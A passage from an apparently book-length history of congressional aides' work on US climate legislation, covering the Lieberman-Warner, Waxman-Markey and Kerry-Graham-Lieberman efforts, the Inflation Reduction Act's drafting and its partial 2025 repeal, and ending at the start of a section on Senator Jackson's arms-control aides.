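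In 2006 Profeta's institute surveyed the staff of 15 wavering senators, and two of the offices asked for help solving the problem. The next year aides to the Republicans Warner and Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Mary Landrieu and Blanche Lincoln met with the institute's experts almost every Friday morning. They designed a reserve. The government would hold back a few allowances from each year's total and release them when prices rose too high. An extra ton of emissions in 2015 would mean one ton less in, say, 2040, so the long-run total would stay the same. A board they nicknamed the "Carbon Fed" would decide when to act.

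All four senators endorsed the concept. Lieberman-Warner included a similar board, whose seven members would serve 14-year terms and could let companies borrow allowances from future years. Waxman-Markey kept a reserve but dropped the board. The idea passed from the Friday meetings into two of the most important climate bills, which is good evidence that aides and outside experts can shape a bill's text.

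It did much less to win votes. In 2009 Landrieu publicly attacked cap and trade's burden on Louisiana manufacturers, and in January 2010 she and Lincoln cosponsored a resolution to stop the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases. Warner had retired by then. The senators' real objections may never have been technical, or the politics of their states may have changed faster than the draft.

Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat who chaired the environment committee, rewrote the bill before its markup in December 2007. Her version covered more than 80 percent of national emissions, up from about 75 percent, and ended free allowances for industry five years sooner. Republicans prepared more than 150 amendments. McIntosh expected only about half a dozen issues to matter on the floor. According to Johnson (2007), in *EE News Interviews ex-NRDC Lieberman Staffer David McIntosh on Bill Prospects*, he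 hoped to write a narrow nuclear provision himself that would not divide the bill's supporters as the 2005 subsidies had.

He never got to use it. The committee approved the bill, with Warner the only Republican in favour. In June 2008 the Senate voted 74 to 14 to begin debate. Two days later Republicans insisted on having Boxer's latest text read aloud, which took eight hours. Two days after that, supporters fell 12 votes short of ending the filibuster, and the leadership withdrew the bill.

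Supporters had hoped for votes on amendments that would guide the next draft. Mounteer (2009) points out in *Comprehensive Federal Legislation to Regulate Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that the Senate never got to nuclear power or to whether states could set stricter limits. The aides therefore learned very little from the debate. The final count was also hard to interpret. Supporters claimed that six absent senators would have voted with them, for a total of 54. But ten Democrats, most of whom had just voted to continue the debate, wrote to their leaders that they could not support the bill as it stood, so fewer than 50 senators would probably have voted to pass it.

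### The House select committee

In the House, the main obstacle was John Dingell, a Democrat who had held up acid rain bills in the 1980s. He became chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee again after Democrats won the 2006 elections. The new speaker, Nancy Pelosi, wanted faster action on climate than she expected from him. In early 2007 she had the House create a Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, chaired by Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

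Dingell already had jurisdiction over the subject and saw the new committee as an intrusion. He said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi settled the dispute by giving the select committee no power to write or report bills. It could hold hearings, investigate and recommend policies. In 2008, it voted to subpoena EPA documents on greenhouse gases that the Bush administration had refused to release.

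The select committee could put pressure on Dingell, but any bill had to go through him. He and Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the coal country of south-western Virginia, published a cap-and-trade draft in October 2008, too late for that Congress to act on it. After the November elections, House Democrats voted 137 to 122 to replace Dingell as chairman with Henry Waxman, his old opponent on acid rain. The change of chairman helped climate legislation far more than the select committee had.

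The committee did give Markey specialised staff when he chaired no committee that could write a climate bill. Ana Unruh Cohen, its deputy director, and Alison Cassady, on Waxman's staff, both worked from 2007 on what became Waxman-Markey, according to Johnson's *Former Waxman-Markey Staffers Ana Unruh Cohen and Alison Cassady Hired* (2019). The select committee closed in January 2011, when the new Republican majority declined to renew it.

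### Writing Waxman-Markey

Waxman's chief counsel for energy and environment, Greg Dotson, had worked for him since 1996. Democrats were in the minority for most of that time, so Dotson spent about a decade preparing for a majority that might never come. Roll Call's *Energy*, a set of staff profiles published during the bill's markup, quotes him as saying that for years he could meet with anyone who asked. Dotson no longer had time for that once Waxman became chair.

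Lorie Schmidt, who drafted much of the climate section, had spent 15 years at the EPA, which would have to run the programme. She thought constantly about how the agency would carry out each clause. Dingell had hired her three years earlier and she stayed when Waxman took over, so the committee kept its most experienced drafter through a bitter change of chair. She told Roll Call that the schedule left her too little time to consult people with the specialised knowledge the bill needed.

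Phil Barnett, the committee's staff director, recalled six months of intensive work, seven days a week, in an interview for *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2016). After the 2008 defeat, Eileen Claussen of the Pew Center, a climate policy group, had concluded that the next proposal would have to be simpler, but Waxman-Markey was about 1,400 pages long. It would have cut covered emissions 83 percent below their 2005 level by 2050 and set rules for renewable electricity, buildings, appliances, vehicles and new coal plants. Each addition gave some members a reason to vote for the bill but also gave opponents something else to attack.

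### How free allowances won votes

Waxman and Markey published a first draft on 31 March 2009. It set the number of allowances but did not specify who would get them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation*. Industry wanted the allowances for free. President Barack Obama had proposed auctioning all of them and had included the expected revenue in his first budget.

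Leaving that part blank gave negotiators a lot to bargain with. If the government issued five billion allowances in a year and each sold for $15, one percent of them would be worth $750 million. They could offer an industry a share of that size without raising the cap, as negotiators had done with acid rain allowances in 1990.

Six weeks of bargaining followed. Boucher spoke for Democrats from coal regions, who feared that electricity bills would rise most where power plants burned coal. The bill gave the electricity sector about 35 percent of the allowances in the early years. Most of these went to the local companies that deliver power, which had to use their value to hold down customers' bills. Half of each company's share depended on its past emissions and half on its sales. A formula based only on sales would have given less to companies that relied on coal and more to those with nuclear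 or hydroelectric power.

Other members had narrower concerns. Mike Doyle, from Pittsburgh, worried that steelmakers would lose business to countries without a carbon price, and manufacturers facing that risk got up to 15 percent of the allowances. Gene Green, from Houston, got about 2 percent for oil refiners. Car makers got 3 percent for a few years to help them build electric vehicles, which mattered to Dingell. Members and lobbyists argued about the percentages, and the aides had to turn each bargain into a formula the EPA could apply while keeping the total at 100 percent.

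In the end the bill gave away about 85 percent of the allowances. Waxman also conceded a smaller required cut in emissions by 2020, 17 percent instead of 20, and a lower target for renewable electricity. The committee approved the bill by 33 to 25, with Boucher, Doyle, Green and Dingell in favour. Four Democrats voted against it and one Republican voted for it.

Critics called the free allowances a gift to polluters, and the government could have auctioned them instead and sent the money to households. But an auction of every allowance would probably have failed in committee, because several of the committee's Democrats came from coal, steel and oil districts and Waxman could not lose many more of them.

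The bill then needed farm-state votes on the House floor. It let companies meet part of their obligation by paying for "offsets", which are emissions reductions made outside the cap, such as by a farmer changing how he tills his soil. Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the agriculture committee, wanted the Agriculture Department rather than the EPA to decide which farm practices qualified, and Waxman and Markey gave in.

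The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. It would have failed if four supporters had switched. An aide to Markey later said it "would not have passed without the White House", which helped secure the last votes. With so small a margin, the allowances, the farm deal and the White House's calls were probably all necessary. A less experienced staff probably could not have finished a 1,400-page bill with so many bargains in it in six months.

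### The Senate talks

John Kerry and Boxer introduced a Senate bill in September 2009. Republicans boycotted the committee's markup, and the Democrats approved the bill without them. That made it obvious that this version could not get 60 votes, so Kerry turned to Graham, whose aide had attended the Friday meetings in 2007. Lieberman joined them.

The three senators and their aides spent the winter on a different bargain, in which Republicans would accept a limit on carbon in return for more offshore drilling and more government loan guarantees for nuclear plants. The draft kept Waxman-Markey's targets for 2020 and 2050. It split up the cap, with separate rules for power plants, factories and transport fuels, and set a firm minimum and maximum price for allowances. After three years of work on reserves and boards, the drafters had accepted something close to the safety valve that industry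 had originally wanted.

The bargain failed in the spring of 2010. On 31 March Obama announced that he would open new areas to offshore drilling, and he asked for nothing in return. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the oil spill turned many Democrats against more drilling. Graham withdrew four days after the explosion, complaining that Harry Reid, the majority leader, planned to take up immigration first. Kerry and Lieberman published the bill without him in May. In July Reid announced that he did not have the votes, and the Senate never debated the bill.

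### Why the Senate effort failed

Skocpol blames the failure of cap and trade on the strategy of the United States Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups formed in 2007. The coalition had negotiated a detailed blueprint for cap and trade before Obama took office. Its leaders assumed that businesses would bring Republican votes. They put most of their effort into bargaining in Washington and into advertising, and did little to organise supporters elsewhere. When conservative protesters filled members' town hall meetings in August 2009, supporters of cap and trade had no comparable movement.

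She compares this with the campaign for health insurance reform, which faced the same president, Congress and recession. The coalition Health Care for America Now raised $47 million and spent most of it on groups in dozens of states, which kept pressing Democrats to vote yes when the bill was in trouble. It became law in March 2010. Climate groups had put even more money into new organisations, so a lack of money does not explain the different outcomes.

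Dotson agrees with part of this. He told Reilly and Bogardus that he and his colleagues had hoped that "if you got businesses on, you got Republicans on". They won over companies, including some in the oil and chemical industries, but broad Republican support never followed. Dotson had spent 13 years on the subject as an aide, yet he had misjudged what would move the other party, as had nearly everyone else on his side.

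Her comparison with health care has a weakness, though. The health bill needed no Republicans, because all 60 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009, but cap and trade never had 60 Democratic votes. Early reports listed at least six Democrats who would have trouble supporting it, including Robert Byrd and the other senator from West Virginia. Skocpol acknowledges this and says that a climate bill always needed some Republican votes. Local organising can strengthen a nervous Democrat's resolve, but it is less clear that it could have changed the vote of a senator whose state depended on coal.

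Senate rules made this worse. In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, won the late Edward Kennedy's Massachusetts seat, and Democrats lost the sixtieth vote they needed to end a filibuster. They finished the health bill through budget reconciliation, which lets budget measures pass by simple majority. They could not do the same for climate, because in April 2009 the Senate had voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for a cap-and-trade bill, with many Democrats among the 67. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would now admire the insiders' strategy. That goes a little far, since even 50 votes were uncertain, but it is a useful warning against judging a strategy only by its result.

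The recession probably mattered more than Skocpol allows. She argues that it cannot have been decisive, because the House passed a climate bill and Congress passed a health bill while unemployment was rising. But people who feared losing their jobs had new reasons to want guaranteed health insurance and to worry about higher energy prices. Government estimates put the cost of Waxman-Markey at less than 50 cents per household per day, while the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed $11.78. In a recession, even the lower figure was hard to sell. One of the studies Skocpol drew on, by the political scientist Judith Layzer, is subtitled "How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda".

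Markey blames the health bill, which he says took over the Senate after the House finished its climate bill in June 2009 and made the politics more complicated. Skocpol replies that the climate bill was ahead of the health bill for much of 2009, and that Obama worked for climate votes in the House months before he worked for health votes there. When environmentalists asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans". The delay did use up several months in which Democrats had 60 seats, but at least six of those Democrats were doubtful, so an earlier vote would probably have failed too.

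Six Republicans voted for McCain-Lieberman in 2003, but by 2010 none would support any version of cap and trade. Turnover explains part of the change. Hill Heat lists three Republicans besides Warner among the first sponsors of Lieberman-Warner: Norm Coleman, Susan Collins and Elizabeth Dole. By July 2009 Coleman and Dole had lost their seats to Democrats and another Democrat had succeeded Warner, so only Collins was left. McCain was still in the Senate, but in 2010 he faced a primary challenger from the right and avoided the issue he had once led on. Environmental groups had counted on him, and one of their leaders told Skocpol, "We invested a lot in John McCain."

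The bill probably failed because it needed several Republican votes just as supporting it became politically risky for them. The recession and the long fight over health care added to the risk. Skocpol is right that the climate coalition noticed this too late and had no one outside Washington to push back. It is much more doubtful that a broader movement could have produced the missing votes by 2010, because building one in the states that mattered would have taken years.

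In Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop*, the activist Bill McKibben replied to Skocpol that getting a policy through Congress was "at best half the battle". He argued that after so much delay, a small price on carbon would achieve less than it would have a decade or two earlier. This objection was awkward for the aides, because each concession that made the bill easier to pass risked making it less adequate to the problem. They had good evidence from the House that a share of allowances could win over a Democrat with a steel mill or a coal plant in his district, but almost none that it could win over a Republican senator.

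## From the failed carbon cap to the Inflation Reduction Act, 2010–2026

After the Senate gave up on cap and trade in July 2010, Congress passed no comprehensive climate law for 12 years. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy but did not limit carbon dioxide emissions. Aides had drafted some of its main provisions years earlier, when Republicans controlled both chambers. In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed or shortened many of them.

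### Who stayed and who came back

Democrats lost the House in November 2010. John Podesta, whose think tank had supported Waxman-Markey, told The New Republic that the party returned in 2011 and decided climate was "just too tough". A few aides kept working on climate policy.

Kenneth DeGraff had worked for Mike Doyle, the Pittsburgh Democrat who bargained for steelmakers in 2009. Around 2011 he moved to Nancy Pelosi's office, where he advised her on climate and technology for 12 of his 18 years on Capitol Hill. Democrats were in the House minority for the first eight of those 12 years, so they could not call hearings or bring their own bills to the floor. In MCJ's podcast interview *Crafting Landmark Climate Legislation with Russell Kenneth DeGraff* (2024), he recalls spending his summers defending the Obama administration's rules against hundreds of amendments to spending bills. He used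 the rest of the time to prepare for a majority.

Bobby Andres, a tax aide on the Senate Finance Committee, worked on a single bill, the Clean Energy for America Act. In *Wyden Thanks Staff for their Hard Work to Pass the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022), Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the committee, says that Andres ran the bill for more than seven years and revised it so often that he could probably recite it in his sleep. Wyden was thanking his own staff, so some exaggeration is likely, but successive versions of the bill are on the public record.

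Other aides left and returned. Greg Dotson, who had spent nearly 20 years in the House and helped lead the drafting of Waxman-Markey, became a law professor at the University of Oregon in 2017. In early 2021 Tom Carper of Delaware, the new chairman of the Senate environment committee, hired him as chief counsel, according to Carper's *Tribute to Greg Dotson* (2022). Dotson now had to write legislation for the Senate, where Waxman-Markey had failed.

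Ana Unruh Cohen and Alison Cassady, who had also worked on Waxman-Markey, returned in 2019 to run the staff of a new House climate committee under Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Like Edward Markey's committee in 2007, it could not write bills. It spent its first 18 months working out what House Democrats could agree on and published a detailed plan in 2020. DeGraff calls the plan a roadmap for the committees that wrote the bills. He is not neutral, because he worked for the speaker who created Castor's committee. But the plan did give those committees a starting point before Democrats won the Senate.

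Pete Wyckoff was a newcomer who had taught forest ecology at a small campus of the University of Minnesota. He came to Washington in 2016 on a one-year science fellowship, much as Leonard Weiss had 40 years before. He spent that year with Senator Al Franken and a second fellowship year at the Energy Department. When Tina Smith took over Franken's seat in 2018, Wyckoff became her energy adviser. Smith had no seniority and no important committee post on climate, but, as Inside Climate News' *Behind the Scenes in the Senate, This Scientist Never Gave Up* explains, she could introduce bills. In 2019 she sponsored one to make electricity suppliers sell more carbon-free power. It did not pass, but it gave her office a place in the negotiations two years later.

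In 2017 Adrian Deveny, legislative director for Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, applied to handle climate policy for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. He was interviewed, then heard nothing for more than a year. In November 2018 Democrats won back the House, and a few days later about 200 young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office. About a month after that, Schumer's office offered Deveny the job. Deveny thinks Schumer had recognised that he needed to know more about climate. The timing suggests that the election and the protest helped, in which case the campaigners had some influence over who handled climate policy for Schumer.

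### From a limit to a tax credit

A carbon cap makes polluters pay, and voters worry about how much of the cost will reach them. A tax credit instead pays companies and households to choose something cleaner, and the cost falls on the federal budget. For example, a wind farm that produced 300 million kilowatt-hours in 2022 could cut its owner's tax bill by about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $7.8 million for the year.

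In *Q&A* (Dumain 2023), Gerry Petrella, Schumer's policy director, said that Democrats who had "been through the wars over cap and trade" had turned to tax incentives and grants that would also bring manufacturing back to the United States. The slow recovery after 2008 had convinced many Democratic economists that the government had spent too little to support it, which made a large public investment easier to propose.

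Congress had subsidised wind and solar power for decades, usually through tax credits that applied to one technology and expired every few years. The Clean Energy for America Act would have replaced dozens of energy tax breaks with a few credits open to any technology with low enough emissions. Max Baucus, Wyden's predecessor as Finance Committee chairman, had published a similar draft in December 2013. Andres probably didn't invent the idea, but kept it in usable form for years after Baucus left the Senate.

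Tax credits also suited budget reconciliation, the procedure Democrats would have to use. In January 2021 they won two runoff elections in Georgia, which gave them 50 of the 100 senators and let Vice President Kamala Harris break ties. Sobczyk and Dillon (2022), in *How Senate Dems broke decadeslong climate losing streak*, report that the party stopped trying to win Republican votes on climate and combined climate policy with most of the rest of its agenda in one reconciliation bill.

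Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, named after Robert Byrd, the West Virginian who had held up the acid rain bills. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A provision also fails if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, says which provisions break the rule.

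An ordinary cap on emissions would have had great difficulty passing that test, because its main purpose is to regulate. A tax credit changes federal revenue by definition, but the conditions attached to it were harder to justify. Petrella recalls that aides had to go over every line with the parliamentarian, and that bonus credits for American-made equipment caused particular trouble. Chief counsel Mike Evans led these arguments for the Finance Committee.

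The rule also affected the House. DeGraff points out that the House could pass anything with 218 votes, but a mistake in its bill could make the whole package lose its protection from a filibuster. Party leaders had left the armed services and foreign relations committees out of the process, so House aides had to give up most of what they wanted on international climate aid.

### The methane charge

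The 2022 law did include one direct charge on pollution. It requires large oil and gas operators to pay for methane they emit above a set threshold. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Understanding the Waste Emissions Charge for Methane*, the original rates were $900 a ton for 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 after that. A company that emitted 10,000 tons over the threshold each year would have owed $9 million for 2024 and $15 million for 2026.

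Dotson worked on this provision for Carper's committee. *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 2022* (Dotson and Maghamfar, 2023), which he wrote with a lawyer who had worked on the House version, explains how the provision got through the Byrd rule. The paper starts with the revenue, which made the charge's effect on the budget easy to demonstrate. The charge would bring in $6.35 billion over fiscal years 2026 to 2031, as the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes the Effects of Charging the Oil and Gas Industry* (2024) confirms.

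The drafters also wrote the charge into the Clean Air Act instead of making it a separate law. An early version said that the EPA could issue rules to carry out the charge. That sentence was vulnerable in a reconciliation bill because it raised no money. The drafters could delete it without losing the authority, and did, because the Clean Air Act already let the agency issue rules for anything in the act. The act also supplied penalties, record-keeping duties and the right of citizens to sue, most of which the drafters might not have been able to put in the bill.

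Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the committee, opposed the methane charge but expected it to survive. "I don't think we can do much with the methane," she said in E&E News' *Methane fee likely to survive 'Byrd bath,' lawmakers say*.

Another clause would have given the EPA $45 million to apply eight sections of the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases. The parliamentarian considered it too broad because it combined so many sections with so many gases, and Republicans had it removed even though a majority of senators had voted to keep it. It was the only clause on the Clean Air Act removed under the Byrd rule. Senator Lindsey Graham also used the rule to strike the title "Inflation Reduction Act", which had no effect on the budget.

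The methane charge complied with the Byrd rule, but with only 50 senators, Democrats also needed the vote of Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the energy committee. At his insistence, the bill offered the industry about $1.5 billion in grants before it charged anyone, and companies could avoid the charge by complying with planned EPA rules on methane. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026) calls it the first direct federal charge on greenhouse gas emissions.

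### The programme Manchin refused

The Clean Electricity Performance Program began as Smith's 2019 bill, which would have required suppliers to sell more clean power. To make it fit the budget rules, aides turned it into a $150 billion programme of federal payments and charges.

In the House version, a supplier that raised its share of clean power by at least four percentage points in a year would receive $150 for each megawatt-hour beyond the first 1.5 points. A supplier that fell short would pay $40 for each megawatt-hour of the shortfall. A utility that sold ten million megawatt-hours a year would collect $37.5 million if it raised its clean share by four points, but would owe $12 million if it managed only one.

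The aides had found a clever way to turn a regulation into a budget measure, and many people thought the resulting programme was the most important part of the bill. But it needed every Democratic vote, and Democrats dropped the whole programme in October 2021 after Manchin objected to the penalties.

Petrella was upset for a moment and then went "back to the drawing board". Schumer's office used its own computer models to estimate how each change to the bill would affect emissions, and Schumer kept asking whether the total cut was still above 40 percent. Wyckoff suggested replacements, including money to clean up heavy industry and larger grants and loans. Smith also gives him some of the credit for "direct pay", which lets cities and nonprofit cooperatives that cannot use a tax credit, because they owe no income tax, receive the same amount in cash.

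After the Inflation Reduction Act passed, three research groups projected that American emissions in 2030 would be 32 to 42 percent below their 2005 level. Much of that drop would have happened anyway. One of the groups, Rhodium Group, had expected a drop of 24 to 35 percent without the law.

### From December 2021 to July 2022

The House passed its Build Back Better bill in November 2021. On 19 December Manchin said he could not explain it to people in West Virginia and would not vote for it. Smith started calling her staff the Never Give Up Caucus and named Wyckoff its founding member. He brought ideas for restarting the talks to meetings of Senate aides.

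Schumer and Manchin resumed negotiations in the spring, with less involvement from the White House and little publicity. On a Thursday in mid-July, Manchin's staff told Petrella that the senator would support only the prescription drug measures before the August recess, because inflation was too high. Petrella got at least 100 Senate aides on a video call so they would not learn this from the news. Some cried. The following Monday morning, Manchin's office texted Petrella to ask for another meeting.

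That month Wyckoff went out for drinks with other aides who had worked on the bill. He didn't know that an agreement was close. Some of the others knew but didn't say so.

Schumer and Manchin announced the agreement on 27 July. Inside Climate News gives the date as 22 July, apparently by mistake. Dumain's interview, published on 28 July 2023, places the anniversary in that week, and DeGraff remembers the deal emerging just after the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, which the Senate approved on 27 July. That bill subsidised computer chip factories and needed Republican votes that might have disappeared if Democrats had seemed close to a climate deal. DeGraff suspected at the time that Manchin had stepped back to let the bill pass, though he says he had no inside information.

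The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on 7 August by 51 to 50, with Harris breaking the tie. The House followed five days later, and President Joe Biden signed it on 16 August.

When Democrats announced the deal, they said its climate and energy part was worth $369 billion. A later estimate, which Inside Climate News credits to the Congressional Budget Office, put it at $391 billion. The later figure is better for the law as passed, but both were forecasts. Congress set no limit on most of the tax credits, so the cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them. In *Greg Dotson is Down to Earth on Climate Legislation* (Dorsch, 2023), Dotson mentions forecasts of more than $1 trillion.

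### How much the drafts mattered

The bill, more than 700 pages long, was announced nine days after the text message to Petrella, which was too little time to write it from scratch. Most of the climate text came from the House bill, which committees had put together in 2021 from older drafts. If the aides had stopped work in December, there might have been nothing ready to pass before the recess when Manchin changed his mind.

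Andres has the best claim to have changed the law itself. The House tax writers' own bill mostly extended the existing credits for wind and solar power. The final law extended the old credits through 2024 and then replaced them with credits based on emissions, as the Clean Energy for America Act had proposed. Without Andres and his colleagues, Congress would probably still have subsidised wind and solar heavily, but it might have done less for technologies that did not yet have a strong lobby.

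It also helped that Manchin never directly opposed the credits. Wyden attributes this to a trip he took to West Virginia ten years earlier at Manchin's invitation. The two senators' relationship may have protected the credits as much as anything in the legislative text.

But the drafts don't explain why Manchin came back to the negotiations. In Roll Call's *Manchin says Democrats' 2022 reconciliation law boosted energy security* (2026), he says he changed his mind after Russia invaded Ukraine and used energy as a weapon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the invasion had begun almost five months before he walked away in July. Petrella thinks Manchin realised over the weekend that this was the last chance to write an energy policy.

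Leah Stokes, a political scientist who campaigned for the law, gives more credit to outside pressure. In a seminar summarised by the Belfer Center, she said that campaigners had persuaded Manchin to return to negotiations, and mentioned a harsh article she wrote about him in The New York Times. But campaigners had already followed him for months, even to his houseboat, when he rejected the bill in December. The criticism that July may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other events in those few days.

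Stokes tells the full story in *The Carbon Wave*, published in September 2026. Deveny and Sonia Aggarwal, a White House climate adviser, are among the book's central figures, according to an episode of Stokes's podcast, A Matter of Degrees, also titled *The Carbon Wave*. The book still treats campaigners as essential. An extract, *'Drops in the ocean can make waves'* (Stokes, 2026), describes how Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's election, a United Nations science report and the protest in Pelosi's office put climate back on the agenda in 2018.

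The New Republic gives aides less credit. It interviewed Deveny and reports that he spent two years collecting proposals from offices and committees, but it traces the main ideas to economists, Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns, the Green New Deal and the pandemic. It describes the final law as whatever Manchin and Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona would accept. This seems right about the law's size and its omissions, such as childcare and most of the penalties for pollution. It is less convincing about details such as direct pay and a methane charge that could pass the Byrd rule, which Sanders's voters had not asked for.

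The elections mattered most. If Democrats had lost either Georgia runoff, Republicans would have controlled the Senate and none of these drafts would have passed in a similar form. Schumer and Pelosi then chose reconciliation, Manchin decided what could stay in, and the aides made sure the resulting law was workable.

### What Congress repealed in 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024. In July 2025 they passed their budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, also through reconciliation. The Senate vote was 51 to 50, the same as for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

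| Part of the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| $7,500 credit for buying an electric car | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for home solar panels and efficiency | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power credits | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen credit | Only for projects begun by the end of 2027, five years early |
| Credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese suppliers |
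| Carbon capture credit | Kept, and raised for some uses |
| Methane charge | Delayed from 2024 to 2034 |
| Unspent EPA climate grants | Mostly cancelled |

Basing credits on emissions made a partial repeal easier to write. Republicans could exclude wind and solar and leave the rest in place, so nuclear and geothermal plants kept a subsidy that Wyden's committee had designed for every clean technology. Direct pay also survived for the remaining credits.

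The Byrd rule now constrained the Republicans. In June 2025 the parliamentarian advised that they could take back the EPA's unspent money but could not use the bill to repeal the agency's authority to run the programmes. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian rejects EV rule repeal, permitting provision* (2025) notes that a future Congress might therefore be able to fund them again. This protected the programmes only slightly, since they could do very little without money.

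Congress had already weakened the methane charge. In February 2025 both chambers voted to cancel the EPA rule that put it into effect, by 52 to 47 in the Senate and 220 to 206 in the House. The charge stayed in the law because that kind of vote can cancel a regulation but not a statute, according to Axios' *GOP's next steps on methane fee* (2025). The July law then delayed the charge for ten years.

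The EPA also tried to recover $20 billion in grants for local clean energy lenders, which it had paid into accounts at Citibank before Biden left office. The new administration got the bank to freeze the accounts and then cancelled the grants. A criminal investigation found no evidence of wrongdoing, and the recipients sued.

The 2022 law also added sections to the Clean Air Act that describe greenhouse gases as air pollutants, and these had looked more secure. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said in Roll Call's *Reconciliation language shores up EPA clean air authority* (2022) that the wording would make it "much harder" to argue that the EPA could not regulate the gases. Republican committee aides replied that the definition applied only to the new sections. By February 2026 the EPA had nevertheless repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health,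 on which most of its climate rules rested. The wording may still help in court.

The law did lead to construction before Congress cut it back. In an August 2026 interview, The Powerline's *Writing About A Changing World*, Stokes credits the law with $185 billion in private investment in factories. She adds that solar, batteries and wind supplied 88 percent of new generating capacity in 2025. That figure includes projects that developers rushed to qualify before the tax credits ended. Stokes also argues that Congress cannot reverse the fall in these technologies' cost. She is probably right, though Chinese manufacturers were responsible for much of that decline.

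### Why investment in Republican districts did not save the law

By May 2025, companies had announced $642 billion of clean energy investment in Republican House districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones since the law passed. Some of the law's designers had hoped this would win Republican support. Eighteen House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to keep parts of the law, but all of those still in Congress in 2025 voted for the bill that cut it.

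To save the credits, these members would have had to vote against President Donald Trump's main bill, which also extended his tax cuts. They could then have faced a primary challenger and lost their seats. Losing a factory that had not opened was a smaller political risk. The *Financial Times* found in 2024 that companies had delayed or paused 40 percent of the largest manufacturing projects announced in the law's first year. By contrast, the wheat farmers who persuaded Congress to relax the Pakistan sanctions in 1998 already had a crop to sell and a customer they were about to lose.

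In a Yale survey in spring 2025, only 35 percent of voters said they had heard "some" or "a lot" about the Inflation Reduction Act. DeGraff had concluded from the 2010 health insurance law that Congress should act early, so that people have time to notice the benefits. Manchin's refusal in December 2021 delayed the 2022 act by eight months, but many of its projects would not have been hiring before the 2024 election even without the delay.

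The companies that received money from the Inflation Reduction Act were poor allies. Solar manufacturers wanted tariffs on Chinese panels, and solar installers opposed them. Large utilities and oil companies accepted the credits while fighting climate regulations. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents private utilities, praised the act in 2022 and then applauded the law that cut it back. Democrats had made a similar mistake with Waxman-Markey by counting on companies for support.

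Republicans also needed money to offset part of their tax cuts, and the credits were an obvious source because ending an expensive credit counts as new revenue. The credits had been easy to pass under the Byrd rule because they had a large effect on the budget. That effect made them just as easy to repeal and increased the savings from repealing them.

Most of the aides had left by then. Dotson went back to Oregon in September 2022, and DeGraff packed up his office on Christmas Eve, shortly before Republicans took over the House and closed Castor's committee. Wyckoff moved to Minnesota to help carry out a state energy law, and Petrella joined Microsoft. The aides could hardly have stopped the repeal from the minority, but House Democrats had to start their next drafts without them. In autumn 2025 they proposed restoring the wind and solar credits, this time as a way to lower electricity bills.

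## Long-serving aides who opposed treaties and climate bills

Dorothy Fosdick advised Senator Henry Jackson on the Soviet Union for nearly three decades, longer than Leonard Weiss worked on proliferation. Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was the Senate's leading critic of arms control agreements with Moscow, and Fosdick and her colleague Richard Perle supplied much of the expertise behind his criticism. Later aides worked against a nuclear test ban and limits on carbon dioxide. They briefed senators, found witnesses and kept files, much as aides on the other side did, but Senate rules usually let them win with fewer votes.

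### Fosdick and Perle in Jackson's office

Fosdick had helped to shape the United Nations, the Marshall Plan and NATO in the 1940s, according to LittleSis, a database of influential people. Perle recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Richard Perle* (1997) that a professor asked him in 1969 to spend a week in Washington and write a report on the coming Senate debate over missile defence. Jackson, one of the senators he talked to, offered him a job. Perle was a graduate student and meant to take one year off, but he stayed for 11.

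By Perle's account, Jackson opposed détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, because he considered the Soviet government illegitimate and dangerous. It had never won a free election, occupied Eastern Europe and was heavily armed. Jackson wanted the United States to match Soviet weapons and contest Soviet influence wherever it spread. He was liberal on domestic policy. He favoured an opening to China before President Richard Nixon did, because he thought China was too weak to threaten the United States but could help contain the Soviet Union.

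In May 1972 Nixon signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 launchers and the United States about 1,700. Nixon's officials accepted the gap because the agreement left out bombers, where the United States was well ahead, and because American missiles carried more warheads. Jackson expected the Soviet Union to catch up on warheads and keep its lead in missiles. He proposed an amendment asking the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit American forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35.

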